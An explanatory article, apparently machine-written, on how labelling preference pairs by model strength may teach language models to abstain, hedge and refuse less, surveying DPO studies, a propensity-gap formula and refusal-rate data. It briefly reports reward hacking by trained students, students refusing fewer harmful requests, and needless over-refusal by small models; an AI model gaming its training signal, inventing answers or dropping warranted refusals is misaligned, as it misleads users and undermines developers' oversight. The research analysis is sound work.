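# How ranking training answers by model strength can teach a language model to be less cautious and less honest

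## Training pairs labelled by model strength, and what counts as caution

In preference tuning, a stage in making chat assistants, a language model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Usually a person or another model reads both answers before marking them. Some developers instead mark the answer from the stronger of two models as better, without reading either. The method is cheap, and models trained this way do well on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. However, if weaker models hedge, decline requests and admit ignorance more often than stronger ones, a model trained this way could also learn to treat caution as a sign of a bad answer.

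### How a chat model learns from pairs

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. This stage takes most of the computing power and produces a model that can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers. *Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hired labelers wrote the first examples for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Preference tuning follows and needs only comparisons between answers, which people often find easier to make than writing good answers themselves.

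A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen answer is "Canberra" and the rejected answer is "I'm not certain, but I think it's Sydney". The chosen answer is correct, but it is also shorter and expresses no doubt. The pair doesn't show which of these differences made the chosen answer better, so a model trained on thousands of such pairs can learn any difference that recurs.

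The older way to use such pairs was to train a reward model on them, meaning a model that gives any answer a score, and then to train the assistant by reinforcement learning to score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model. Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, write the method out as follows. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. $P_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the student, the model in training, gives answer $y$, and $P_{ref}(y|x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the student from before training. Each answer gets a score

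$$r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log P_\theta(y|x) - \log P_{ref}(y|x)\big)$$

and the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big).$$

An answer's score measures how much more likely the student has become to give it since training began, and the loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. At the start, both scores are zero and the loss is about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Xu and colleagues used, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63.

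The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' likelihoods, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) observed this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of 32- or 14-billion-parameter models, and the student ended up worse than it began. The formula also has no term for truth or quality. The label only determines which answer gets the plus sign, so a mistaken label trains the model in the wrong direction on that pair.

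### Four ways to label a pair

People can label a pair by reading both answers and picking one, but human comparisons are expensive and annotators often disagree. A language model can instead act as a judge and score or rank the answers. This is cheaper per pair, but large datasets are still expensive to label. Xu and colleagues put the cost of having GPT-4 annotate a set of five million examples at $150,000, and Geng and colleagues give about $10,000 for the GPT-4o judgements behind Tülu 3, an openly documented family of chat models. Language-model judges also tend to favour longer answers. A trained reward model can score answers at little cost, but it carries over errors from the comparisons it was trained on. All three methods evaluate both answers to produce a label, which can be called a "judge label".

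To label a pair by model strength, the developer has two models answer the same prompt and marks the answer from the larger or higher-ranked model as chosen, without a reader judging either answer. Xu and colleagues define one model as superior to another if people would, on average, prefer its answers, but the developer applies this average to every pair. Xu and colleagues add that people may prefer the superior model's answer for many reasons, none of which the label records.

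### Strength labels since 2023

*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, May 2023) describes an early version of this method. The aim was to avoid the human labour used for InstructGPT, which included 13,000 written answers and 33,000 comparisons. Kim and colleagues had LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters answer 10,000 machine-written prompts, each preceded by a few sample conversations. They ranked the answers by the rule of thumb that larger models, more samples and better samples give better answers. After filtering, they trained a reward model on the remaining 13,000 or so pairs and used it to train an assistant called ALMoST. The labels therefore reflected both model size and prompt quality. Prompt quality turned out to matter more, as the 7-billion model with the best samples outscored the 30-billion model with ordinary ones.

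Kim and colleagues filtered out answers containing phrases such as "I don't know", which they regarded as failures, so the reward model didn't learn whether admitting ignorance should win or lose. They then tested ALMoST before and after reinforcement learning, using a benchmark in which a model picks the more helpful, harmless or honest of two answers. Helpfulness rose from 79.7 to 81.4, while honesty fell from 65.6 to 62.3. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 31.5 to 38.0. Kim and colleagues explain the split by noting that honesty in the first benchmark has to do with expressing uncertainty.

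Honesty fell while helpfulness rose, as one would expect if strength labels penalise doubt, but the evidence is thin. The benchmark has 221 questions in four categories, so the drop comes to about two questions. The reward model, which learned from the labels directly, also scored 78.7 on honesty, higher than any assistant in the comparison.

In October 2023 Xu and colleagues labelled training pairs by model strength alone, ranking GPT-4 above ChatGPT and ChatGPT above InstructGPT. They based this order on a public leaderboard, where GPT-4 won 83.5% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and 95.3% of those with InstructGPT, and ChatGPT won 89.4% of its comparisons with InstructGPT. They then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which had already been trained to imitate ChatGPT and GPT-4, to prefer GPT-4's answers to InstructGPT's. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against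 a baseline that imitated ChatGPT rose from 72.8% to 77.3%.

Intel used the same idea for a well-known public set of 12,859 pairs. The chosen answers always come from OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Intel generated the rejected answers with Llama-2-13b-chat, a 13-billion-parameter model, as Hugging Face's *Intel Neural-Chat 7b* (2023) describes.

In all these cases the stronger model was better than the student, or at least larger. Geng and colleagues dropped that condition in July 2025, partly because of cost and partly because nobody has strong answers for many tasks. They proposed the delta learning hypothesis, that a student can improve from the difference in quality within a pair even when the chosen answer is no better than what the student already writes. They first took judge-labelled pairs and removed every answer by a model about as good as the student or better. SFT on the chosen answers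 lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

They then labelled the answers by model size instead of using a judge. For an 8-billion-parameter Tülu student, answers by Qwen 2.5 3B became the chosen ones and answers by Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones. The student's average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when trained on the original Tülu 3 pairs, which had needed much larger models and the GPT-4o judge. Writing the answers took about 6% of the original computation. These results make strength labels attractive to any developer on a budget, so it is worth looking for side effects that the eleven benchmarks do not measure.

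### How often the label is right

Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their Qwen pairs, and it agreed with the size label on 80.5% of them. For comparison, they cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Size is therefore a good stand-in for the judge, though this doesn't show that the judge is right. They also trained one student on each set of labels, with the answers unchanged. The average scores were close, at 63.4 for size labels and 62.9 for judge labels, but the gap was larger on TruthfulQA, where the student started at 46.8 and reached 57.7 with size labels and 62.4 with judge labels. TruthfulQA tests for common falsehoods, so these gains don't show whether either student became less willing to admit doubt.

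*Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial by Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, reports a similar check on Intel's pairs. A GPT-4 Turbo judge reversed about 2,000 of the 12,859 labels and rated the two answers equal in another 4,000 pairs. Excluding ties, it agreed with the strength label in roughly 77% of pairs, close to the figure for the Qwen pairs. The judge is from the same family as GPT-4, one of the models whose answers the labels favoured, so it may have rated those answers too highly.

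A judge's verdict is still an opinion, but size labels can also be checked against known correct answers. In June 2026, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for seven pairs of models, each a larger and a smaller member of one family. Four pairs answered multi-step questions with the help of a search tool, and three solved grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Correct answers can settle a label only when exactly one of the two answers is right, which was the case for 17.6% to 23.6% of the answer pairs. Among those, the larger model was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time in search and about 66% of the time in mathematics, so about a third of the mathematics labels that could be checked were backwards.

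In roughly four fifths of the pairs, neither answer is more correct than the other. Sun and colleagues write that both answers in these pairs are usually wrong, but they give no counts. Their other results support this for search, where the larger models score only 22 to 27 out of 100 on the benchmark that supplied the questions. The claim fits the mathematics results poorly. The models that wrote those answers score between 62 and 84 on GSM8K itself, so most of these mathematics pairs probably contain two right answers.

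Pairs with two wrong answers matter for honesty because a check against the correct answer marks both "I don't know" and a confident invention as wrong. When neither model can answer a question, the larger one may make up a name while the smaller one says it found nothing. The strength label then marks the made-up name as better, and DPO pushes the student towards inventing answers and away from admitting that it doesn't know. If the larger model is the one that says it found nothing, the same rule teaches honesty. Sun and colleagues did not count how often either happens. A judge can also get such a pair wrong, but it reads both answers. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work in which students improved from pairs of wrong answers when the chosen answer was less wrong. In that work, a GPT-4 judge was the best of the labelling methods tried.

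### Kinds of caution

Caution, as an umbrella word, covers hedging, abstention and refusal. Calibration and sycophancy are separate properties that preference tuning can also change.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | An answer in words that mark it as uncertain | "I think the treaty dates from 1848, but check this." |
| Abstention | Declining to answer because the model does not know or the question has no answer | Asked who will win an election in 2090, the model replies that nobody can know. |
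| Refusal | Declining a request because the model judges it harmful or not allowed | Asked how to get into a neighbour's locked flat unnoticed, the model replies that it won't help. |
| Calibration | The match between how confident a model is and how often it is right | Of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy | The user insists that 7 times 8 is 54, and the model agrees. |

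Abstentions and refusals can look alike, since both may open with "I cannot". But a model misleads people about what it knows if it abstains too rarely, and helps with requests it should decline if it refuses too rarely. Training could change one behaviour without changing the other, so a test of refusals is weak evidence about whether a model admits ignorance.

Caution is warranted when a model hedges an answer that turns out to be wrong or refuses to help a burglar, but needless when it hedges on the capital of France or refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. The sample prompt that Kim and colleagues gave their models calls for an assistant that adds a caveat when it is unsure but "doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful".

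The rate of hedging or refusing is a poor measure of harm on its own, because a student that loses only needless caution has improved. Imagine a student that gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, and hedges on 30 of each. Removing 20 hedges from right answers would make the student clearer without harming users, while removing 20 from wrong answers would take away warnings that users needed. Either change lowers the hedging rate from 60% to 40%. An experiment can distinguish them only if it also records which answers were right, or which requests were harmful.

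### The hypothesis in three steps

The worry about strength labels is a chain of claims, and it needs all of them.

1. The weaker model is more cautious. On the same prompts it hedges, abstains or refuses more often than the stronger model does.
2. The strength label therefore tracks caution. Where the two answers differ in caution, the more cautious one is usually the rejected one, although nobody decided that it should be.
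3. The student generalises. DPO makes cautious wording less likely on the training prompts, and the change carries over to new prompts, including those where caution is warranted.

Whether the weaker model in a pair is more cautious depends on the models and prompts. If the stronger model hedges more, the same training should make the student more cautious. Geng and colleagues reason similarly when they suggest that one of their students became easier to trick into unsafe answers because the larger Qwen model was easier to trick than the smaller one. They also checked their Qwen pairs by hand for recurring differences, and found that the larger model was more often correct, gave more detail, and wrote out its reasoning where the smaller one gave only a result. They did not list caution as a difference, but they warn that their list is incomplete.

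There is stronger evidence that a student can generalise from a difference nobody cares about. Geng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected answer had two. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on the three-heading answers lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word its own heading. When the two-heading answer was chosen instead, DPO lowered the average to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, the average barely changed. The labels came from a count of headings, so this is evidence about DPO and not about strength labels as such. It is also a favourable case, because headings were the one difference that every pair was built to show. In pairs written by two ordinary models, caution would be one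 difference among several, and a student ought to learn some of the others, such as correctness.

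## How a fixed pair of models turns a habit into a label

How strongly training pushes a student away from caution depends on how well caution predicts which answer wins. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this when pairs are labelled by model strength. The formula needs only how often the stronger model shows a habit and how often the weaker one does.

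### The propensity gap

Suppose one model writes every chosen answer in a dataset and another writes every rejected answer. For any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list or an admission of ignorance, let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's answers that have it, and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's answers that do. The difference $p_c - p_r$ is the propensity gap.

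Now imagine a guesser who has to pick out the chosen answer in each pair but can see only whether each answer has the feature. If the chosen model shows the feature more often overall, the guesser picks the answer that has it. If the chosen model shows it less often, the guesser picks the answer that lacks it. When the two answers don't differ in the feature, the guesser tosses a coin. Curci and colleagues show that the guesser's accuracy is

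$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert .$$

The proof is short. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has the feature, $b$ the share in which only the rejected answer has it, and $t$ the share in which both do. Suppose that the chosen model shows the feature more often. The guesser is then right in all of the first group, wrong in all of the second, and right half the time in the remaining pairs, so

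$$\mathrm{Acc} = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b).$$

Since $p_c = a + t$ and $p_r = b + t$, the difference $a - b$ equals $p_c - p_r$. If the rejected model shows the feature more often, the guesser makes the opposite guess and the sign flips, so the formula takes the absolute value.

Curci and colleagues prove the formula assuming that the two models answer independently. The derivation above doesn't need that assumption, because the share of pairs in which both answers have the feature cancels out. This is useful when the feature is caution, since a hard question may well make both models hedge.

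If the stronger model hedges in 10% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%, the guesser is right 60% of the time. Hedging is a weak clue to which model wrote which answer in any one pair, but it favors the same guess throughout the dataset.

### Why more data does not help

Random labelling errors do limited damage in a large dataset because errors in different directions mostly cancel out. But if a developer has the same two models answer ten times as many prompts of the same kind, the propensity gap between them stays the same size, and the student sees ten times as many examples of it.

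The formula also holds within any group of prompts, such as mathematics problems or coding tasks, if we use the two models' rates for that group. Two models can therefore have the same overall rate but very different rates in particular subjects. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics and half about medicine. The stronger model hedges on 40% of the mathematics prompts and 10% of the medical ones, and the weaker model's rates are reversed. Both hedge on 25% of all prompts, so hedging has no overall connection with the label. Within each subject, however, whether an answer hedges predicts the label with 65% accuracy. A student can easily tell a medical question from a mathematical one, so it could learn to hedge less on medicine and more on mathematics.

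*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical support for this, using a simplified student that scores each answer by adding up its weighted features. DPO leads this student to rely on features that are irrelevant to an answer's quality, even with unlimited data of the same kind. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to two properties of the pairs. An irrelevant feature may be more common on one side, which is the propensity gap. It may also occur together with a relevant feature and so partly predict the label. Abstention would often meet the second condition, because an abstention is never a correct answer to a question that has one.

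If a developer draws the answers from many models instead of two, the average gap across all the pairings replaces the gap between the fixed pair. Curci and colleagues note that this average need not be zero. If stronger models generally abstain less, abstention will still predict the label.

### What happened when students trained on one pair

Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Many models had written the answers in that dataset, and a language model had judged them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts, had a single pair of models write new answers, and marked the larger model's answer as chosen. They then trained six students on each version of the dataset for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs. The table shows how the students' average score on seven benchmarks changed when Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected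 ones. The benchmarks cover instruction following, mathematics, coding, science questions and common falsehoods.

| Student | Score before | Change with judge labels, many models | Change with strength labels, one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 40.2 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.4 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 36.0 | +2.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 44.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
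| Aya 23 8B | 37.5 | +1.8 | +0.8 |

Every student improved with the judge-labelled data, but half of them got worse with data from the single pair. Curci and colleagues then tried four more pairs on four of the students, using larger models for the chosen answers and other model families. Averaged over all five pairs, these students gained between 0.1 and 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 to 3.8 points from judge labels. For Mistral 7B, though, two of the five pairs did at least as well as the judge-labelled data.

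These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that strength labels did as well as judge labels for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu student. The choice of student may explain the difference. Geng and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, and its average rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for judge-labelled data. When Curci and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version on their single pairs, its average over four benchmarks fell by 0.1 points, whereas the original data raised it by 4.8. But the two studies also used different prompts and generators, so size may not be the reason. Training settings may also matter, since Curci and colleagues found that strength-labelled pairs needed unusually low learning rates, meaning smaller adjustments at each step, and that higher rates left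 some students worse than before training.

Reward accuracy is the share of training pairs in which the student gives the chosen answer a higher DPO score than the rejected one. It was about 27% higher with single pairs than with the judge-labelled data, even though the benchmark gains were smaller. The students became better at telling the two generators' answers apart without becoming correspondingly better at the tasks. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model does well on its training objective without learning what the developer intended.

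We would expect higher reward accuracy if students learn generators' habits, but there are other possible explanations for it. The judge-labelled dataset has different answers as well as different labels, so the true difference in quality within a pair probably changed too, and a larger difference is easier to learn. Judges also make inconsistent choices, which no student could predict well.

Curci and colleagues also looked for the habits themselves, the most obvious of which was length. In the two Qwen3 pairs and the Gemma 2 pair, the chosen answer was longer 81% to 87% of the time, so a guesser could recover most labels by picking the longer answer. In the judge-labelled data, the chosen answer was longer 55% of the time. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the two OLMo 2 pairs the chosen answer was longer only 44% to 48% of the time, and students trained on those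 pairs still gained little.

They therefore tested formatting, using answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems. They recorded eleven features of each answer, including bold text, bulleted lists, a box around the result, and the four hash signs that mark the final answer in GSM8K. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers using these features alone, leaving out length. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so 50% means guessing and 100% means perfect separation. The AUROC was 83% for one of the OLMo 2 pairs and 100% for another pair, which they had picked to show how extreme the problem can get. For that extreme pair, a student could sort every answer by its formatting without checking the mathematics.

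None of the eleven features concerns hedging, abstention or refusal. The only benchmark close to honesty was TruthfulQA, which doesn't measure willingness to admit ignorance. Each of the four students' scores on it changed by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the five pairs. The formula holds for any feature, including abstention, but Curci and colleagues did not measure how often their generators abstained or whether the students picked up the difference, so applying their result to caution is an inference.

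### An invented example with abstentions

As an invented example of what the formula would mean for honesty, suppose a strong and a weak model each answer the same 1,000 factual questions. The strong model is right on 60%, wrong on 35% and abstains on 5%. The weak model is right on 30%, wrong on 40% and abstains on 30%.

The number of pairs of each kind depends on whether the two models struggle with the same questions. The table below compares two cases. In the first, the models' results are independent, so one model's result on a question doesn't help predict the other's. In the second, their results overlap as much as possible, so the strong model gets right every question the weak one does, and the weak model abstains only where the strong one is wrong or also abstains.

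| Strong model (chosen) | Weak model (rejected) | Pairs if independent | Pairs if the same questions are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 180 | 300 |
| Right | Wrong | 240 | 300 |
| Right | Abstains | 180 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 105 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 140 | 100 |
| Wrong | Abstains | 105 | 250 |
| Abstains | Right | 15 | 0 |
| Abstains | Wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Abstains | Abstains | 15 | 50 |

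In the independent case, exactly one model abstains in 320 pairs, and the label marks the abstention as worse in 285 of them, or 89%. In 180 of those, the chosen answer is right, so the label is reasonable. In the other 105, the label ranks a wrong answer above an abstention. It does the reverse in only 20 pairs.

A guesser who always picks the answer that doesn't abstain is right in those 285 pairs and in half of the 680 pairs where both answers abstain or neither does. That makes 625 out of 1,000, an accuracy of 0.625, which matches the formula's result for rates of 5% and 30%.

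When the same questions are hard for both models, the accuracy is still 0.625 because the two rates haven't changed, but the pairs are different. The weak model's abstentions are no longer ranked below right answers. The number of pairs that prefer a wrong answer to an admission of ignorance rises from 105 to 250, and no pair has the opposite preference. Two models of the same family, trained on similar text, probably find many of the same questions hard, so real data may well lie between the two columns.

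The same rates could also be harmless. If the weak model abstained only on questions that the strong model got right, no wrong answer would be ranked above an abstention. The propensity gap therefore shows how well abstention predicts the label, but a developer would have to check the answers to count the pairs that reward a confident mistake.

In the independent case, right answers beat wrong ones 240 times to 105, and wrong answers beat abstentions 105 times to 20. A student that could distinguish only these three kinds of answer would minimize the DPO loss by scoring right answers highest, wrong answers next and abstentions lowest. The optimal gap between its scores for a wrong answer and an abstention would be $\log(105/20)$, or about 1.7.

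With $\beta$ at 0.1, the student would reach a score gap of 1.7 only by making wrong answers about 16 million times as likely as before, relative to abstentions. Training normally stops long before that point, but until then the loss keeps pushing the student away from abstaining. When the same questions are hard for both models, the gap that minimises the loss is infinite, because no pair ever favours an abstention over another answer.

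### Students can go further than the examples

DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers, so the chosen answers don't limit how far the student can shift. In the invented example, a student that imitated the strong model would abstain on 5% of questions, as that model does, but DPO could push its rate well below that.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Geng and colleagues. They trained a model to prefer answers with three bold headings to answers with two, and its average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1. The training used only 16,384 pairs of answers, all written by the model itself. Each prompt asked for bold sections, and a program checked that the answers had exactly the required number. On one test prompt, the trained model wrote 89 headings where it had written five before. SFT on answers with nine headings raised the average only to 24.6.

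The difference in headings was the same in every pair, so no pair penalized adding more headings. The loss can then keep falling for as long as training continues, much as it would for abstentions in the second column of the table.

Geng and colleagues also tried a more ordinary difference between answers, the strength of the model that wrote them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. By design, the chosen answers were no better than what the 8B model could already write. Even so, its average over eight benchmarks rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, it fell to 63.2. If the 3B model had abstained more often than the 8B model, the same process could have made the 8B model abstain less than it did before training, but Geng and colleagues did not test this.

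There is also evidence that students pick up the everyday differences between chosen and rejected answers in large datasets. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Dolci, a preference dataset that was made for the open model Olmo 3 and combines strength labels with judge labels. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to measure which groups of features were more active on chosen answers than on rejected ones. They used these measurements to predict how a Llama 3.1 8B student would change, then trained the student with DPO and compared its answers before and after.

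The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. One prediction was that the student would refuse fewer harmful requests, and after training it did. When Bhalla and colleagues made separate predictions for particular kinds of prompt, the figure dropped to 58%. They attributed the drop to the small size of many of these groups, often about 0.1% of the data. A habit confined to one subject can therefore affect the student, but less predictably than one found throughout the dataset.

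*DCRM* (2025) compares several common preference datasets and reports a similar pattern. The more prominent a difference is between chosen and rejected answers, the more strongly it appears in the student's answers after training, whether or not the difference is relevant.

### What the delta learning theorem guarantees

Geng and colleagues prove that a student can improve by learning from two weaker teachers. Their proof shows that training moves the student in the right direction even when many individual labels are wrong. However, it covers only the student's overall accuracy, so it doesn't settle whether the student becomes less cautious.

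The setting is logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model. A model is a list of $d$ numbers, $\theta$. It sorts inputs, which are also lists of $d$ numbers, into two classes. A perfect model, $\theta^*$, defines the correct class of every input. The inputs follow a bell curve that is the same in all directions, so a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, with smaller angles giving higher accuracy.

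Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, classify each input, and $\theta_c$ is more accurate on average. Training makes the student more likely to give the stronger teacher's label and less likely to give the weaker teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$v_\Delta = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

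that is, towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. Since the stronger teacher is closer to $\theta^*$, part of this movement always goes towards $\theta^*$. The remainder reflects the particular mistakes that each teacher makes, and it can do harm if it reinforces the student's own mistakes. The theorem states that training helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, n > 0 .$$

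Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student line up with $\theta^*$, with 1 for a perfect match, and $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' mistakes lines up with the student's mistakes. If the condition holds, $d is large enough and training stops in time, the student becomes more accurate with high probability. With too much training, the student starts to pick up the teachers' mistakes.

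The condition is easy to meet when $d$ is large. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so $n$ is usually small. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student has 80% accuracy and the teachers have 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

Models in this setting can't express caution, because they must assign every input to one of two classes and can't abstain. But suppose caution were a direction in the same space, perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and that the stronger teacher measured 0.1 along it and the weaker teacher 0.4. The update would push the student 0.3 units away from caution while pushing it towards $\theta^*$. If the stronger teacher were the more cautious one, the update would push the student towards caution instead. In both cases the theorem's condition could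 hold and accuracy could rise.

The claim that most pairs of teachers work also depends on the assumption that their mistakes point in random directions. That is reasonable for unrelated errors, but not for a habit that varies with model size. If small models are regularly more cautious than large ones, nearly every pair will push the student in the same direction, and using a different pair from the same families won't change that.

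### Whether better answers outweigh the habit

Defenders of strength labels can reply that stronger models give better answers, so the student would learn mostly from the difference in quality. On this view, a small loss of caution might be acceptable, especially if much of that caution was needless.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this reply. The study paired solutions to mathematics problems by a 3-billion-parameter model with those of stronger models, and always marked the stronger model's solution as chosen. A language model rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether each step followed from the one before. Solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.5 to 1.1 points higher than the 3-billion-parameter model's, depending on the criterion, and those by a 49-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 to 2.1 points higher.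 An 8-billion-parameter student trained on these pairs did better on science and coding tests as the chosen model became stronger, although its mathematics scores changed little. The strength labels therefore carried information about quality, and the student appears to have used it.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues paired solutions from a single model, covering all four combinations of right and wrong final answers for the preferred and rejected solutions. Training on each combination raised the student's mathematics score, from 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. A higher average benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the labels taught the student to favour true answers.

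Geng and colleagues found that benchmark gains levelled off once GPT-4o rated the chosen answers about 0.55 points higher than the rejected ones on a five-point scale. Pairing a model with a much weaker one may therefore bring no further gain in ability, but it will still widen the propensity gap if the weaker model is also much more cautious.

In the invented example, correctness and abstention predict the label almost equally well. The strong model is right on 60% of questions and the weak one on 30%, so a guesser who could see only which answers were correct would have an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.625 for one who could see only which answers were abstentions. A student can learn both to be correct more often and to abstain less.

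A difference in caution is also easier to detect than a difference in quality. An abstention is usually obvious from the first few words, but a student can recognise a correct answer only if it has learned something about the subject. When it hasn't learned enough to answer a question, it can't distinguish a true answer from a plausible invention, but it can distinguish both from "I don't know". On these questions, where admitting ignorance matters most, the student can learn little from the difference in quality but can still easily detect the difference in caution.

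How well abstention predicts the label depends on the actual gap between the two models' abstention rates. If the weak model in the example abstained on 7% of questions instead of 30%, abstention would predict the label with an accuracy of only 0.51, and correctness would be a much stronger signal.

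## Whether weaker models really are more cautious

In some families of chat models the smaller model refuses or abstains more often, as the hypothesis about strength labels requires, and in others the larger one does. Researchers found this by giving the same prompts to finished models and counting refusals or abstentions. They did not train models on preference pairs, whether labelled by strength or by a judge, so their results test only the first step of the hypothesis, that weaker models are more cautious. The differences in refusal and abstention rates show which behaviour strength labels would favour if a developer used the same models to generate training answers.

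### Refusals

The clearest evidence that weaker models are more cautious comes from Llama 2, a family of chat models that Meta released in 2023. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models 414 survey questions about public issues, repeating each question ten times and reordering the options each time. They counted a refusal when the model picked the survey's "Refused" option or declined to give an opinion. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 51.4% of the time. The refusal rate fell as model size increased, to less than 10% at 70 billion parameters.

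If a developer labelled pairs of answers from these two models by strength, the propensity gap for refusal would be more than 41 points. Someone who always picked the answer that didn't refuse would pick the stronger model's answer over 70% of the time. Some of the refusals lost by training on these labels would be needless. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in which each question has a correct answer.

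However, size may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues also tested two versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. The newer version refused more often than the older one, probably because of stronger safety training, and scored slightly higher on MMLU (53.6 against 52.0). A developer who ranked the newer version above the older would teach the student to refuse more. Most of the models also refused less when the prompt was stricter about the format of the answer.

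These figures are weak evidence about how models respond to harmful prompts, because a model that declines to share a view on gun control may still help with a dangerous request. The larger of the two Qwen generators that Geng and colleagues used was less cautious on harmful prompts.

### Small models that fail to answer

Two studies from 2024 found that larger models give more wrong answers where smaller ones give no answer. This is weaker evidence that smaller models are more cautious than it seems, because much of what they produced was broken text.

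Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and editing or reformatting text, each with 15 phrasings. They classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidance fell as developers made the models larger and tuned them to follow instructions, and wrong answers replaced much of it. GPT-4 showed almost no avoidance. As questions got harder, errors usually grew at least as fast as avoidance did, so the models did not reserve avoidance for hard questions.

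However, "avoidant" covered any output that wasn't recognizably an answer. If an untuned model continues an addition problem by writing another one, the output counts as avoidant even though it contains no admission of ignorance. Most avoidant outputs from the untuned models were of this kind. A larger share of the tuned models' avoidant outputs were statements such as "I don't know", although Zhou and colleagues did not find this consistently. Genuine abstention may therefore have become more common in some models even as total avoidance fell.

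Among the tuned GPT models, avoidance rose slightly from text-davinci-003, a late InstructGPT model, to GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and then fell in GPT-4. If Xu and colleagues' prompts produced the same pattern, their pairs ranking ChatGPT's answers above InstructGPT's would have slightly favoured avoidance, and their pairs ranking GPT-4's answers above ChatGPT's would have penalised it.

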